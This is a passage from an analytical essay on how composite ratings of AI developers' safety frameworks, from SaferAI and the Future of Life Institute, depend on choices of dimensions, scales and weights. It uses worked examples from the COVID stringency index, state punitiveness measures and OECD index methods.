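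In the Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in all six dimensions, so removing any one dimension leaves them in the top three. Any single dimension would also give the same top three.

In SaferAI's index, the scores for risk identification and risk analysis have a correlation of 0.91. An index builder who concluded that both measure how well a company describes its risks could average them into one dimension. Together they would then make up a third of the total score instead of half. Microsoft would move up to fourth with 20.7%, followed by Meta with 20.0%, Google DeepMind with 19.8% and Amazon with 19.5%.

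However, a high correlation doesn't prove double counting. Looking for dangers and deciding how much danger to accept are different tasks, and a company that does one well may tend to do the other well. If the dimensions are components of strictness, both belong in the total. A better check is to read the indicators and see whether the same evidence earns marks in more than one dimension.

In their published reasoning, Stelling and colleagues cite one passage of Anthropic's framework three times. In it, Anthropic says it expects its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessment results. They cite the passage under risk identification for outside validation of risk models, under risk treatment for outside checks on how Anthropic monitors its safeguards, and under governance for internal audit. The internal audit score is worth about 0.6 points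 of Anthropic's total, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point. Similarly, NVIDIA's "regular safety drills" help it score 75% for both emergency procedures and risk culture.

Some of this overlap between dimensions is reasonable, since a drill can both prepare staff for an emergency and make them take risks more seriously. But the overlap means the printed weights understate how much some practices count. At least eight of SaferAI's indicators, spread over three dimensions, give credit for some form of outside scrutiny. Anyone who wanted to know how much outside scrutiny counts in the index would have to add up the weights of all these indicators.

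SaferAI's nested weights limit the effect of overlapping indicators within a group but not across groups, as Anthropic's audit clause shows.

Overlap is harder to measure in the Future of Life Institute's index because the reviewers choose their own weights. Three of the index's four indicators on governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, and SaferAI's criteria for frameworks also cover whether staff can speak up safely. Signing the Seoul commitments counts as an indicator under information sharing and also raised the framework grades of companies that have no framework. A company that ignores the Institute's survey loses credit on the indicator for responding and leaves the reviewers with less evidence for the other indicators.

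### When the scope changes between editions

SaferAI's 2024 ratings are hard to compare with its later ones because it stopped counting research and scored only frameworks. A TIME article reproduced on Longterm Wiki reported lower scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a later round, in which Meta had 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of research, so the change could have lowered their scores more than most companies'. Their frameworks or SaferAI's standards could also have changed, and the totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

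Stelling and colleagues say they keep their methodology fixed so that readers can track progress, but it has changed in smaller ways since the narrowing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists twelve criteria for risk identification, while the March 2026 paper lists nine. Meta's risk identification score fell from 33% in the 2025 document to 23% in the 2026 paper. Its risk analysis score fell from 36% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) to 27% in the 2026 paper.

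Meta's total nevertheless barely changed, from 22% to 21%. If the July 2025 tables and the earlier total come from the same round of ratings, Meta's score for risk treatment rose from below 8% to 20%, a change that the total doesn't reflect.

The Future of Life Institute has changed the number of indicators and companies in its AI Safety Index with every edition. The first had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and covered six companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had 34 indicators and covered seven companies. The next edition had 35 indicators and eight companies, and the July 2026 edition has 37 and nine. The review panel also changed between December 2025 and July 2026, when two of the eight reviewers left and one new reviewer joined.

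The two indicators added in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms dimension. That dimension can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost when it fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, an F covers scores from zero to just under 0.7, and the dimension counts for a sixth of the total. xAI's grades fell much further for information sharing (from C to D) and governance (from D to F).

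Meta's score rose despite the new indicators. Its grade for current harms dropped from a D+ to a D-, but its grades improved in four of the other five dimensions. Without the current harms dimension, its average would have risen from about 1.0 to 1.4, roughly twice the increase in its published score.

Removing the whole dimension from both editions is a crude correction, because it also discards the seven indicators that didn't change. SaferAI could correct its own index more precisely by recalculating both editions from the criteria they share. The Institute can't do this, even with its confidential grades, because its reviewers grade only whole dimensions.

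## What a weight means once scores are put on a scale

After choosing the dimensions, the builder of an index has to score the wording of each policy and put the scores on a common scale before adding them. The choice of scale changes the effect of the weights. With the same four dimensions and equal weights, Anthropic ranks first in SaferAI's table on the original scale, and OpenAI ranks first on three others.

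### How the stringency index scores a lockdown

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Oxford recorded each government's policies day by day in the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database described in *Variation in Government Responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Anania and colleagues, 2022). The tracker's stringency index combines nine policies, from school closures to public information campaigns, into a score from 0 to 100.

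Each policy has an ordinal scale, a list of levels in order of strictness. For schools, 0 means no measures and 1 means that the government recommends closing or major changes to how schools operate. At level 2 it orders some types of school to close, and at level 3 all of them. A second entry, called a flag, records whether the policy covers the whole country or only part of it. According to *COVID Policies*, a guide to the data, eight of the nine policies have a flag (the exception is international travel controls). The score for one policy on one day is:

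score = 100 × (v − 0.5(F − f)) / N

Here v is the policy's level and N is the highest level on its scale. F is 1 if the policy has a flag and 0 if it doesn't, and f is 1 if the policy has a flag and also covers the whole country, and 0 otherwise. A policy limited to one region therefore loses half a level. A policy at level 0 always scores 0.

The table works through one day in an invented country.

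| Policy | Level | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 2 of 3 | National | 66.7 |
| Workplace closures | 2 of 3 | One region | 50.0 |
| Cancelled public events | 2 of 2 | National | 100.0 |
| Limits on gatherings | 3 of 4 | National | 75.0 |
| Public transport closures | 0 of 2 | None | 0.0 |
| Stay-at-home rules | 1 of 3 | One region | 16.7 |
| Limits on internal movement | 1 of 2 | National | 50.0 |
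| International travel controls | 3 of 4 | No flag | 75.0 |
| Public information campaigns | 2 of 2 | National | 100.0 |
| Stringency index (average) | | | 59.3 |

The order of the levels is hard to dispute, but the formula also assumes that the steps between them are equal. Moving from no measures to a recommendation adds as much to the score as moving from a recommendation to an order. A government scores 27.8 if it only recommends closing schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelling events, staying at home and avoiding travel. A government that orders every school and all non-essential workplaces to close, and does nothing else, scores 22.2. The first government therefore ranks as stricter, though few people living under the two sets of rules would agree.

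One level also adds more points to the index for some policies than for others. It adds 5.6 points on the two-level scale for public events and 2.8 on the four-level scale for gatherings. The index treats regional differences just as roughly. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* explains that a country with varying rules gets the level of its strictest region. The index subtracts the same half level whether that region holds 2% of the population or 60%.

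### Uneven steps and letter grades

SaferAI's seven levels (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%) are closer together near the ends, where Stelling and colleagues wanted finer distinctions. The weighted mean therefore counts a move from 25% to 50% as two and a half times a move from 0% to 10%, but wanting finer distinctions doesn't show that this ratio is right. Under the weighted mean, a company that barely mentions five new criteria, raising each from 0% to 10%, gains only as much as one that raises a single criterion of the same weight from 25% to 75%.

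If the scale's steps were equal, a score of 10% would become 17% and 25% would become 33%. Amazon's coverage of known risks and its search for unknown ones would then contribute 10 points to its risk identification score instead of 7. Most scores in SaferAI's index are low, so equal steps would raise most totals and give more credit for bare mentions. The uneven scale is arguably better suited to vague documents, but it still reflects a judgement about value.

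Letter grades involve the same kind of judgement. On the grade-point scale that the Future of Life Institute uses, neighbouring grades are usually 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but an F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7. If one reviewer gives a company an F and another gives it a D, the average is 0.5, whereas two D- grades average 0.7. Spacing all the grades equally would make these two averages the same, but it wouldn't change the order of the nine companies calculated from their July 2026 letter grades.

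### Four ways to put scores on a common scale

Scores on different dimensions may still have different units or spreads, and index builders use several kinds of normalisation to deal with this. The simplest is to replace scores with ranks. A coarser version sorts the cases into equal groups, as Kutateladze did with his quintiles. Minimum-maximum scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 100:

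scaled score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A standardised score, or z-score, measures how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The table applies all four to SaferAI's governance scores for six of the twelve developers. It uses quarters because twelve doesn't divide evenly into fifths.

| Developer | Original score | Rank | Quarter (3 is highest) | Minimum-maximum | Standardised |
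|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 1 | 3 | 100 | 2.21 |
| G42 | 38% | 2 | 3 | 74 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 3 | 3 | 67 | 1.05 |
| Microsoft | 24% | 4 | 2 | 40 | 0.14 |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 5 | 2 | 38 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | 7% | 12 | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

Anthropic leads G42 by eleven points and Microsoft leads NVIDIA by one, but ranking turns both gaps into a single rank. Scoring by quarters loses even more information, since Anthropic and OpenAI share the top score despite being 14 points apart. An advantage of ranks for policy texts is that ranking on a single indicator requires no assumption about the size of the steps between scores.

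Minimum-maximum scaling and standardising both keep the relative distances within a dimension but change how a gap on one dimension compares with a gap on another. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain that minimum-maximum scaling gives every dimension the same range but not the same standard deviation. Standardising does equalise the standard deviations, but they note that it may work badly when a few cases are extreme. It also makes editions of an index harder to compare, because the average and the spread change with each new set of scores.

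### What rankings hide about American states

In her 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Measuring Punitiveness*, Martin chose standardised scores after finding that Frost's rankings did not show how far apart states were. Oklahoma and Iowa rank third and fourth for how readily they imprison people, with about 19 and 17 prison admissions per 100 arrests. Maryland and Washington rank 26th and 27th, and both have about 10. The states in each pair are one rank apart, even though the gap between Oklahoma and Iowa is larger.

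Martin built two scales for 48 states. One adds the number of people sent to prison per 100 felony arrests to the number put on felony probation, averaged over 2014 to 2016. Georgia has the highest total, 32, followed by Kentucky with 29. On the other scale, which is standardised, 34 of the 48 states lie within one standard deviation of the average, and Martin concludes that states are more alike than earlier work suggested. Quintiles would not show how close or far apart the states are. Georgia and Virginia, with totals of 32 and 20, would both be in the harshest group, and Michigan, with 19, would be in the next.

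She then sorts the states into four types by splitting each scale at its average, which brings back some of the problem. Alabama counts as low on court-ordered punishment with a total of 15, and Arkansas counts as high with 16.

The second scale covers laws that restrict people with felony convictions. Martin scores four kinds of law from 0 to 1: bans on voting, cash welfare and food aid, and the lack of protection in hiring. She writes that each then "carries the same weight". But voting bans have five levels and food-aid bans have three, so easing a ban by one level lowers a state's score by 0.25 for voting and 0.5 for food aid.

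### A weight as an exchange rate

In a weighted mean, the ratio of two weights tells us how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. If a developer loses one point on dimension A, its total stays the same when it gains this many points on dimension B:

gain needed on B = w_A / w_B

SaferAI's equal weights mean that a one-point gain in governance makes up for a one-point loss in risk analysis. The weights of its individual indicators vary widely, and a commitment to halt development counts almost four times as much as having an executive risk officer. A developer whose score for that commitment fell from 50% to 25% would lose 0.8 points overall. It could regain them by raising its risk officer score from zero to 100%, so anyone who finds that trade unacceptable disagrees with the weights.

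Martin's first scale also contains an exchange rate, although she doesn't present it as one. By adding prison and probation sentences, she treats one prison sentence as equal to one probation sentence. Georgia ranks first because it puts 28 people per 100 arrests on probation, though it sends only 4 to prison. If a prison sentence counted twice as much as a probation sentence, Kentucky, Vermont and Idaho would all pass Georgia.

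Weights determine how many points on one dimension make up for a point on another, but that ratio holds only for the scale on which it was set. After standardising, equal weights make one standard deviation of risk analysis (6.9 points on SaferAI's scale) count as much as one standard deviation of governance (12.1 points). One point of risk analysis then makes up for 1.75 points of governance, even though the stated weights are still 25% each.

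### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A weight sets how many points an item can add to a score, though people often read it as a statement of the item's importance. *Differential impact of government lockdown policies on reducing air pollution levels*, a study of Europe, describes the nine policies in the stringency index as contributing equally, and each can add at most 11.1 points. But if every government runs a full information campaign, every country gains 11.1 points and the campaigns don't affect the ranking.

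Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Differences in publications then account for 78% of the variation in the total, and each of the others for 11%. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, but when scores are uncorrelated the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

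Giving all three scores the same variance doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each explains 66% of the variation in the total, and publications explain 23%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two correlated scores carry much of the same information. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for too little, even though all three weights are equal.

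To measure effective importance, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect:

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

Here y is the total score, x is the score on one dimension, E(y | x) is the average total among developers with that score, and V is the variance. S is the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if every developer had the same x. When the relationship between x and y is linear, S is the square of their correlation.

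Paruolo and colleagues measured the main effects in six published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but their main effects were all close to 0.8. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two dimensions had the same weight, but one had a main effect of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth, because some of the index's dimensions were negatively correlated.

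The next table gives the same measure for SaferAI, calculated from the rounded scores in the March 2026 version, which predate Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0. The calculation assumes straight-line relationships because twelve developers are too few to fit curves. The fourth column uses an older measure, which divides the variance of the total among the dimensions according to each dimension's covariance with the total. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect because these shares can be negative, though none is negative here.

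| Dimension | Weight | Standard deviation | Share of the total's variance | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 8.0 points | 20% | 0.67 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 6.9 points | 17% | 0.60 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 11.2 points | 31% | 0.79 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 12.1 points | 32% | 0.70 |

Risk treatment and governance together have half the weight but supply 63% of the variation in the totals, because developers differ more on them than on the other dimensions. The dimensions' main effects are closer together, since a developer that does well on one dimension tends to do well on the others. By the discrepancy measure that Paruolo and colleagues use, SaferAI's weights match effective importance better than those of five of the six indices they examine.

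A category can add a lot to the variation in the totals and still follow the order of the developers less closely than other categories do. Governance has a large main effect but the lowest rank correlation with the overall score, because much of its spread comes from the high scores of Anthropic, G42 and OpenAI.

### Changing the weights to match the intended importance

If weights don't produce the intended importance, a builder can look for weights that do. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) use a computer search to adjust the weights until each dimension's share of the sum of the main effects is as close as possible to its target. They also split each main effect into a part due to correlation with the other dimensions and a part due to the dimension alone.

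The search worked well for the Water Retention Index, which scores how well European landscapes hold water. Its five indicators had equal weights but very unequal influence. The slope of the land had about three times as much influence as groundwater. The indicators were only weakly correlated, and weights between 10% and 29% made their influence equal.

The same approach failed for the Resource Governance Index, which covers oil, gas and mining in 58 countries, because its dimensions are strongly correlated. Its builders wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of the other three dimensions. The search gave reporting practices a weight of 130% and safeguards a weight of −46%, so countries would lose points for having better safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places.

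Converting scores to ranks doesn't solve the problem either. The Good Country Index averages each country's ranks on seven components, so the components have nearly the same spread. But peace and security has less than 2% of the total influence instead of a seventh, because it is negatively correlated with the other six.

SaferAI's dimensions are also strongly correlated. The part of each dimension that the other three cannot predict explains about 1% of the variation in the total for risk identification, 1% for risk analysis, 4% for treatment and 6% for governance. Almost all of each dimension's influence therefore comes through its correlation with the others. To give the four dimensions equal main effects, the weights would have to be about 1% for risk identification, 58% for risk analysis, 10% for treatment and 31% for governance.

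Those weights would be a poor choice for measuring strictness. Risk identification gets almost no weight because the other scores, especially risk analysis, already predict it, but a company that stopped looking for dangers would still have a weaker framework. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly and treat them as a way to learn how an index behaves. For SaferAI, the weights show that equal influence would be a poor goal if the dimensions are components.

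An indicator's effective importance also depends on which developers are compared. If all twelve score zero on an indicator, it has no influence on the current ranking, but its weight still determines how much a developer would gain by scoring on it. For example, the first company to earn full marks for not interfering with outside evaluators would gain 0.19 points.

### SaferAI's table on other scales

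Standardising is a milder correction that removes the differences in spread but leaves the correlations unchanged. The table below compares it with two other methods. Each column shows the equally weighted average of the four dimensions, with the developer's rank in brackets. In the last column, lower is better.

| Developer | Original scores | Minimum-maximum | Standardised | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
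| Anthropic | 34.3 (1) | 86 (2) | 1.45 (2) | 2.0 (2) |
| OpenAI | 33.3 (2) | 90 (1) | 1.53 (1) | 1.8 (1) |
| G42 | 24.3 (3) | 56 (3) | 0.45 (3) | 4.8 (3) |
| Meta | 21.3 (4) | 55 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 5.3 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 (5) | 50 (5) | 0.23 (5) | 5.6 (5) |
| Microsoft | 18.0 (6=) | 35 (8) | −0.24 (8) | 6.8 (6) |
| Amazon | 18.0 (6=) | 37 (7) | −0.16 (6=) | 7.0 (7) |
| xAI | 16.0 (8) | 38 (6) | −0.16 (6=) | 7.1 (8) |
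| NVIDIA | 15.5 (9) | 29 (9) | −0.43 (9) | 7.5 (9) |
| Magic | 11.0 (10) | 19 (10) | −0.78 (10) | 9.4 (10) |
| Naver | 9.8 (11) | 10 (11) | −1.05 (11) | 9.9 (11) |
| Cohere | 7.8 (12) | 5 (12) | −1.24 (12) | 11.0 (12) |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by 6 points on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis, while Anthropic leads by 3 on treatment and 14 on governance. Anthropic's leads add up to more in points (17 to 13), but OpenAI's add up to more in standard deviations (1.76 to 1.42). xAI also gains from standardising, because its weakest dimensions are the two with the widest spreads.

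The new order at the top is no more secure than the old one, because OpenAI's lead is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and unrounded scores could reverse it. Standardising gives the same order as keeping the original scores and using weights of about 28% for risk identification, 33% for risk analysis, 20% for treatment and 19% for governance, so a builder who standardises in order to be neutral is in effect choosing those weights.

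There is a good case for leaving SaferAI's scores as they are. They already share a scale on which 50% means much the same thing for every indicator, and developers may really differ more in governance than in risk analysis, which standardising would hide. The case for standardising is that a wide spread can also come from the scoring, for instance if one checklist is easier to satisfy than another or one researcher uses more of the scale. A different researcher scored governance, so its wider spread could reflect how that researcher used the scale.

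Standardised and minimum-maximum scores also depend on the scores of the other developers in the table. If a thirteenth company published a framework that scored 50% on risk analysis and fell within the existing range on everything else, OpenAI's lead on risk analysis under minimum-maximum scaling would shrink from 30 scaled points to 16. Anthropic would move back into first place, even though neither company had changed its framework.

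## How rankings change when the weights change

Changing SaferAI's weights can reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, as can changing the scale. How much this matters depends on whether there is a good way to choose the weights and how much they have to change before two developers swap ranks.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building indices. It covers weighting methods based on statistics and on asking people, and concludes that weights are value judgements whichever method the builder uses.

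Most indices use equal weights. The best argument for them is that a builder with no reason to think one dimension matters more than another has no reason to weight them differently. Equal weights also make it harder to accuse the builder of favouring a particular developer. Their main fault is that choosing them doesn't look like a decision. The OECD warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. When Stelling and colleagues describe their method, they say that the four dimensions count equally but don't argue for it.

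A builder can instead ask experts to set the weights. In the simplest version, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the weights are the average of their answers. The argument for this method is that experts can tell a vital safeguard from a minor one, which no formula can. But the OECD finds it workable only for about ten or twelve indicators, because people lose track of their own priorities when there are more. Experts may also give extra weight to whatever needs attention most urgently. An expert alarmed that no developer guarantees outside evaluators' freedom to report might weight that indicator heavily, then lower the weight once a few developers had given the guarantee.

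In another version, experts compare two indicators at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The comparisons expose contradictions, such as an expert who puts A above B, B above C and C above A. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Four dimensions need 6, and SaferAI's 65 indicators would need 2,080 if an expert compared every pair directly.

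In both versions, experts judge importance in the abstract, but a weight in an average determines how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. The OECD therefore also describes conjoint analysis, which market researchers use. Experts would rank imaginary frameworks, some with strong governance and weak thresholds and others the reverse, and the analyst would work out which weights best explain their rankings. This measures the trade-offs more directly, but it needs many respondents, and few people may have read a dozen safety frameworks.

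### Weights from the data

Statistical methods take the weights from the scores themselves. The usual one is principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between cases. The main argument for it, given in *Chapter 6 Weights* (part of the documentation of an index of inclusive growth), is that it reduces the risk of bias from experts' opinions.

The first principal component of SaferAI's standardised March 2026 scores captures about 70% of the variance. The OECD's method converts this component into weights of about 28% for risk identification, 26% for risk analysis, 25% for risk treatment and 20% for governance. These weights are fairly close to equal, but applying them to the original scores cuts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from one point to about a tenth of a point.

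The method has the same fault as weights based on the correlations in Kutateladze's index. Governance gets the smallest weight because it correlates least with the other three dimensions, regardless of how much good governance contributes to safety. The OECD notes that the method gives no weights if the indicators are uncorrelated.

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting also takes weights from the data, but it gives each case its own set. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, apply it to countries. If nobody knows the right weights, they argue, a country's relative strengths are evidence of its priorities, and the index should use whatever weights make that country look best. With s for a score and w for a weight, the composite score of developer c would be:

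C = the highest possible value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

The weights can't be negative, and no developer may score above 100% under them. If a developer scores below 100% even with the weights most favourable to it, at least one rival scores higher under those same weights, so the choice of weights doesn't explain the shortfall. The scale used for each dimension doesn't affect the results, because doubling every score on a dimension would halve its weight.

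Meta's best dimension relative to the leaders is risk analysis, where it scores 27% and OpenAI scores 28%. Putting all the weight on risk analysis gives Meta 27/28, or 96%, of OpenAI's score. Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 100%, G42 gets 81%, and Google DeepMind and xAI tie at 75%. xAI does that well only because its 5% for risk treatment is not counted.

Cherchye and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how much any one indicator can contribute to the total. A more basic difficulty is that the premise suits governments better than AI developers. A country may have chosen to spend on schools before roads, and its score can be weighted to reflect that choice. But a company that says little about protecting its models from theft hasn't shown that protection matters less in its case. Benefit-of-the-doubt scores also can't show further progress by the best performers, because they are already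 at the maximum of 100%.

### One index with five sets of weights

The OECD tried several of these methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents, internet use and years of schooling, for 23 countries. The table gives the ranks of six of those countries.

| | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Experts dividing points | Experts comparing pairs |
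|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 1= | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Finland comes first under every set of weights and Slovenia last or next to last, but Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. South Korea rises to second when experts set the weights by comparing pairs of indicators, because they give more than 20% of the weight to each of two indicators where it does well, technology exports and university enrolment. The two expert methods also weight university enrolment differently, at 18% and 25%.

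There is a reasonable argument for each method, so choosing a better one can't settle the order of close competitors. The calculations below show which parts of SaferAI's ranking depend on the choice of method. They use the rounded scores from the March 2026 version of its table, which predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Break-even weights

A break-even weight is the weight at which two developers change places. Anthropic trails OpenAI by 6 points on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis, and leads by 3 on risk treatment and 14 on governance. Suppose governance has weight g and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic's lead is then:

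14g + (−6 − 7 + 3) × (1 − g) / 3

Setting this to zero gives g = 3.33 / 17.33, or about 19%. OpenAI leads if governance counts for less than that. For any pair, with d as one developer's lead on the chosen dimension and m as its average lead on the other three:

break-even weight = m / (m − d)

If d and m have the same sign, the developer that leads with equal weights leads whatever weight that dimension has.

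| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI passes Anthropic | above 36% | above 34% | never | below 19% |
| Meta passes G42 | above 50% | above 44% | never | below 14% |
| Google DeepMind passes Meta | never | below 10% | above 34% | never |

So which developer ranks first depends mainly on how much weight governance gets compared with describing and analysing risks. If governance, such as committees and audits, counts for a fifth of the total, Anthropic still ranks first, but narrowly. Google DeepMind ranks first only if risk treatment counts for more than a third. One could easily favour that weighting, since treatment is the dimension that covers actual protections.

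These thresholds are approximate because SaferAI's table gives whole percentages. If rounding favoured one side on every dimension, the governance threshold for first place could be as low as 13% or as high as 25%, and the treatment threshold for Google DeepMind and Meta could be as low as 25% or as high as 44%. At a threshold of 25%, each pair would be tied under equal weights.

The governance weight at which OpenAI would tie Anthropic depends on where the weight taken from governance goes. If it all went to risk analysis, they would tie when governance's weight fell to about 20%. If it all went to risk treatment, where Anthropic also leads, governance's weight would have to fall to about 16%.

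### The order that holds for every set of weights

If one developer scores at least as high as another on every dimension, as Anthropic does compared with G42, no set of weights can reverse their order. This is true of 33 of the 66 pairs of developers in SaferAI's table.

| Developer | Never behind | Never ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | everyone except OpenAI and Meta | nobody |
| OpenAI | everyone except Anthropic and G42 | nobody |
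| G42 | Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere | Anthropic |
| Meta | Magic, Cohere | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Magic, Cohere | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Naver, Cohere | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Amazon | Naver, Cohere | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 |
| xAI | nobody | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| NVIDIA | Naver, Cohere | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 |
| Magic | nobody | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind |
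| Naver | nobody | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA |
| Cohere | nobody | everyone except xAI, Magic and Naver |

Either Anthropic or OpenAI dominates each of the other ten developers, so no choice of weights can put anyone else alone in first place. This is a stronger result than any single ranking because it doesn't require agreement about what matters, only about the scores. OpenAI dominates Meta only because it leads by one point on risk analysis. The appendix of the same paper gives Meta a five-point lead on that dimension, and with those figures an index that put almost all the weight on risk analysis would rank Meta first.

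xAI is the hardest developer to place. It dominates nobody, because Cohere, last overall, beats it on risk treatment by 12% to 5%. Only the two leaders dominate it. Depending on the weights, xAI can finish anywhere from fourth to last.

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, dominance determines much more of the order at the top. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's on all six dimensions, OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are higher than Meta's on every one. Judging by the letter grades alone, changing the weights can't change the order of these top four. But Anthropic and OpenAI share a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety, and OpenAI may have the higher unpublished score on either. If so, concentrating the weight on those two dimensions could put OpenAI first.

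### Treating all weightings as equally likely

Dominance does not settle the order in the other half of SaferAI's pairs, and in some of these the order depends more on the weights than in others. One way to measure this is to calculate the share of all possible weightings under which each developer in a pair ranks higher. In *σ-µ efficiency analysis*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues score cases this way over the whole set of admissible weights.

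Geometry gives the share for Meta and Google DeepMind. Each set of four weights that sum to 100% is a point in a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each corner puts all the weight on one dimension, and the centre represents equal weights. Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment, so its overall score is higher only in a region around the treatment corner.

To find the edges of that region, start at the treatment corner, where Google DeepMind leads by 7, and move towards the identification corner, where it trails by 1. After a fraction x of the way, its lead is 7(1 − x) − x, which reaches zero at x = 7/8. Towards the analysis corner, where it trails by 6, the lead reaches zero at 7/13 of the way, and towards the governance corner, where it trails by 4, at 7/11. Google DeepMind's region is the small tetrahedron that a flat cut through these three points slices off.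 Its share of the whole volume is the product of the three fractions:

7/8 × 7/13 × 7/11 = 0.30

Google DeepMind leads in 30% of all weightings and Meta in the other 70%.

Anthropic leads OpenAI at two corners, so the calculation has one more step. The tetrahedron measured from the governance corner extends past the treatment corner, and the part outside has to come off again:

14³ / (20 × 21 × 11) − 3³ / (9 × 10 × 11) = 0.594 − 0.027 = 0.57

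Anthropic ranks first in 57% of all weightings and OpenAI in 43%. With equal weights, the two are one point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind. But the order of Anthropic and OpenAI changes more easily, because their strengths differ more and a change in the weights therefore moves the gap between them further.

Greco and colleagues also calculate how much each case's score varies across the weightings, and penalize large variation as a sign of instability. The standard deviation is 1.7 points for OpenAI and 5.0 for Anthropic. OpenAI has similar scores on all four dimensions, so it gets about 33% almost regardless of the weights. Anthropic's average score is slightly higher but its score varies much more with the weights, so a cautious reader could reasonably prefer either company.

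The 57% is the share of weightings under which Anthropic leads, assuming all weightings are equally likely, not the probability that Anthropic has the better framework. The OECD describes a common way to draw weights at random: pick a number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, divide each by their sum, and repeat this 10,000 times. This method produces near-equal weights more often than extreme ones. With these weights, Anthropic would lead in 64% of cases.

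### Keeping the weights within a defensible range

A more serious objection is that most of these weightings are unreasonable. One gives risk identification 90% of the total, which nobody has proposed. A ranking that holds under every reasonable weighting shouldn't be considered unreliable because it changes under unreasonable ones, so the test should be repeated without them. Suppose that each dimension must have between 15% and 35% of the total, so that none counts for more than about two and a third times as much as another.

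| | Lead with equal weights | Share of all weightings | Share with each weight at 15–35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 1.0 points | 57% | 80% |
| G42 over Meta | 3.0 | 66% | 98% |
| Meta over Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 70% | 95% |
| Google DeepMind over Microsoft | 2.3 | 69% | 96% |
| Microsoft over Amazon | 0.0 | 49% | 50% |
| Amazon over xAI | 2.0 | 63% | 92% |
| xAI over NVIDIA | 0.5 | 54% | 69% |
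| NVIDIA over Magic | 4.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Magic over Naver | 1.3 | 71% | 97% |
| Naver over Cohere | 2.0 | 81% | 100% |

The objection is largely right, because most of the doubt about the order of neighbouring developers came from extreme weights. With those weights excluded, 54 of the 66 pairs keep the same order throughout the range, compared with 33 before. Anthropic and OpenAI always take the first two places, and Cohere always comes last.

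Even if we accept this objection, first place still depends on the weights. OpenAI leads in a fifth of the defensible weightings, including one that gives 30% each to risk identification and risk analysis and 20% each to the other two. Under that weighting, OpenAI scores 32.6% and Anthropic 32.1%. Someone building an index might well choose these weights if they thought that companies must understand a danger before they can manage it.

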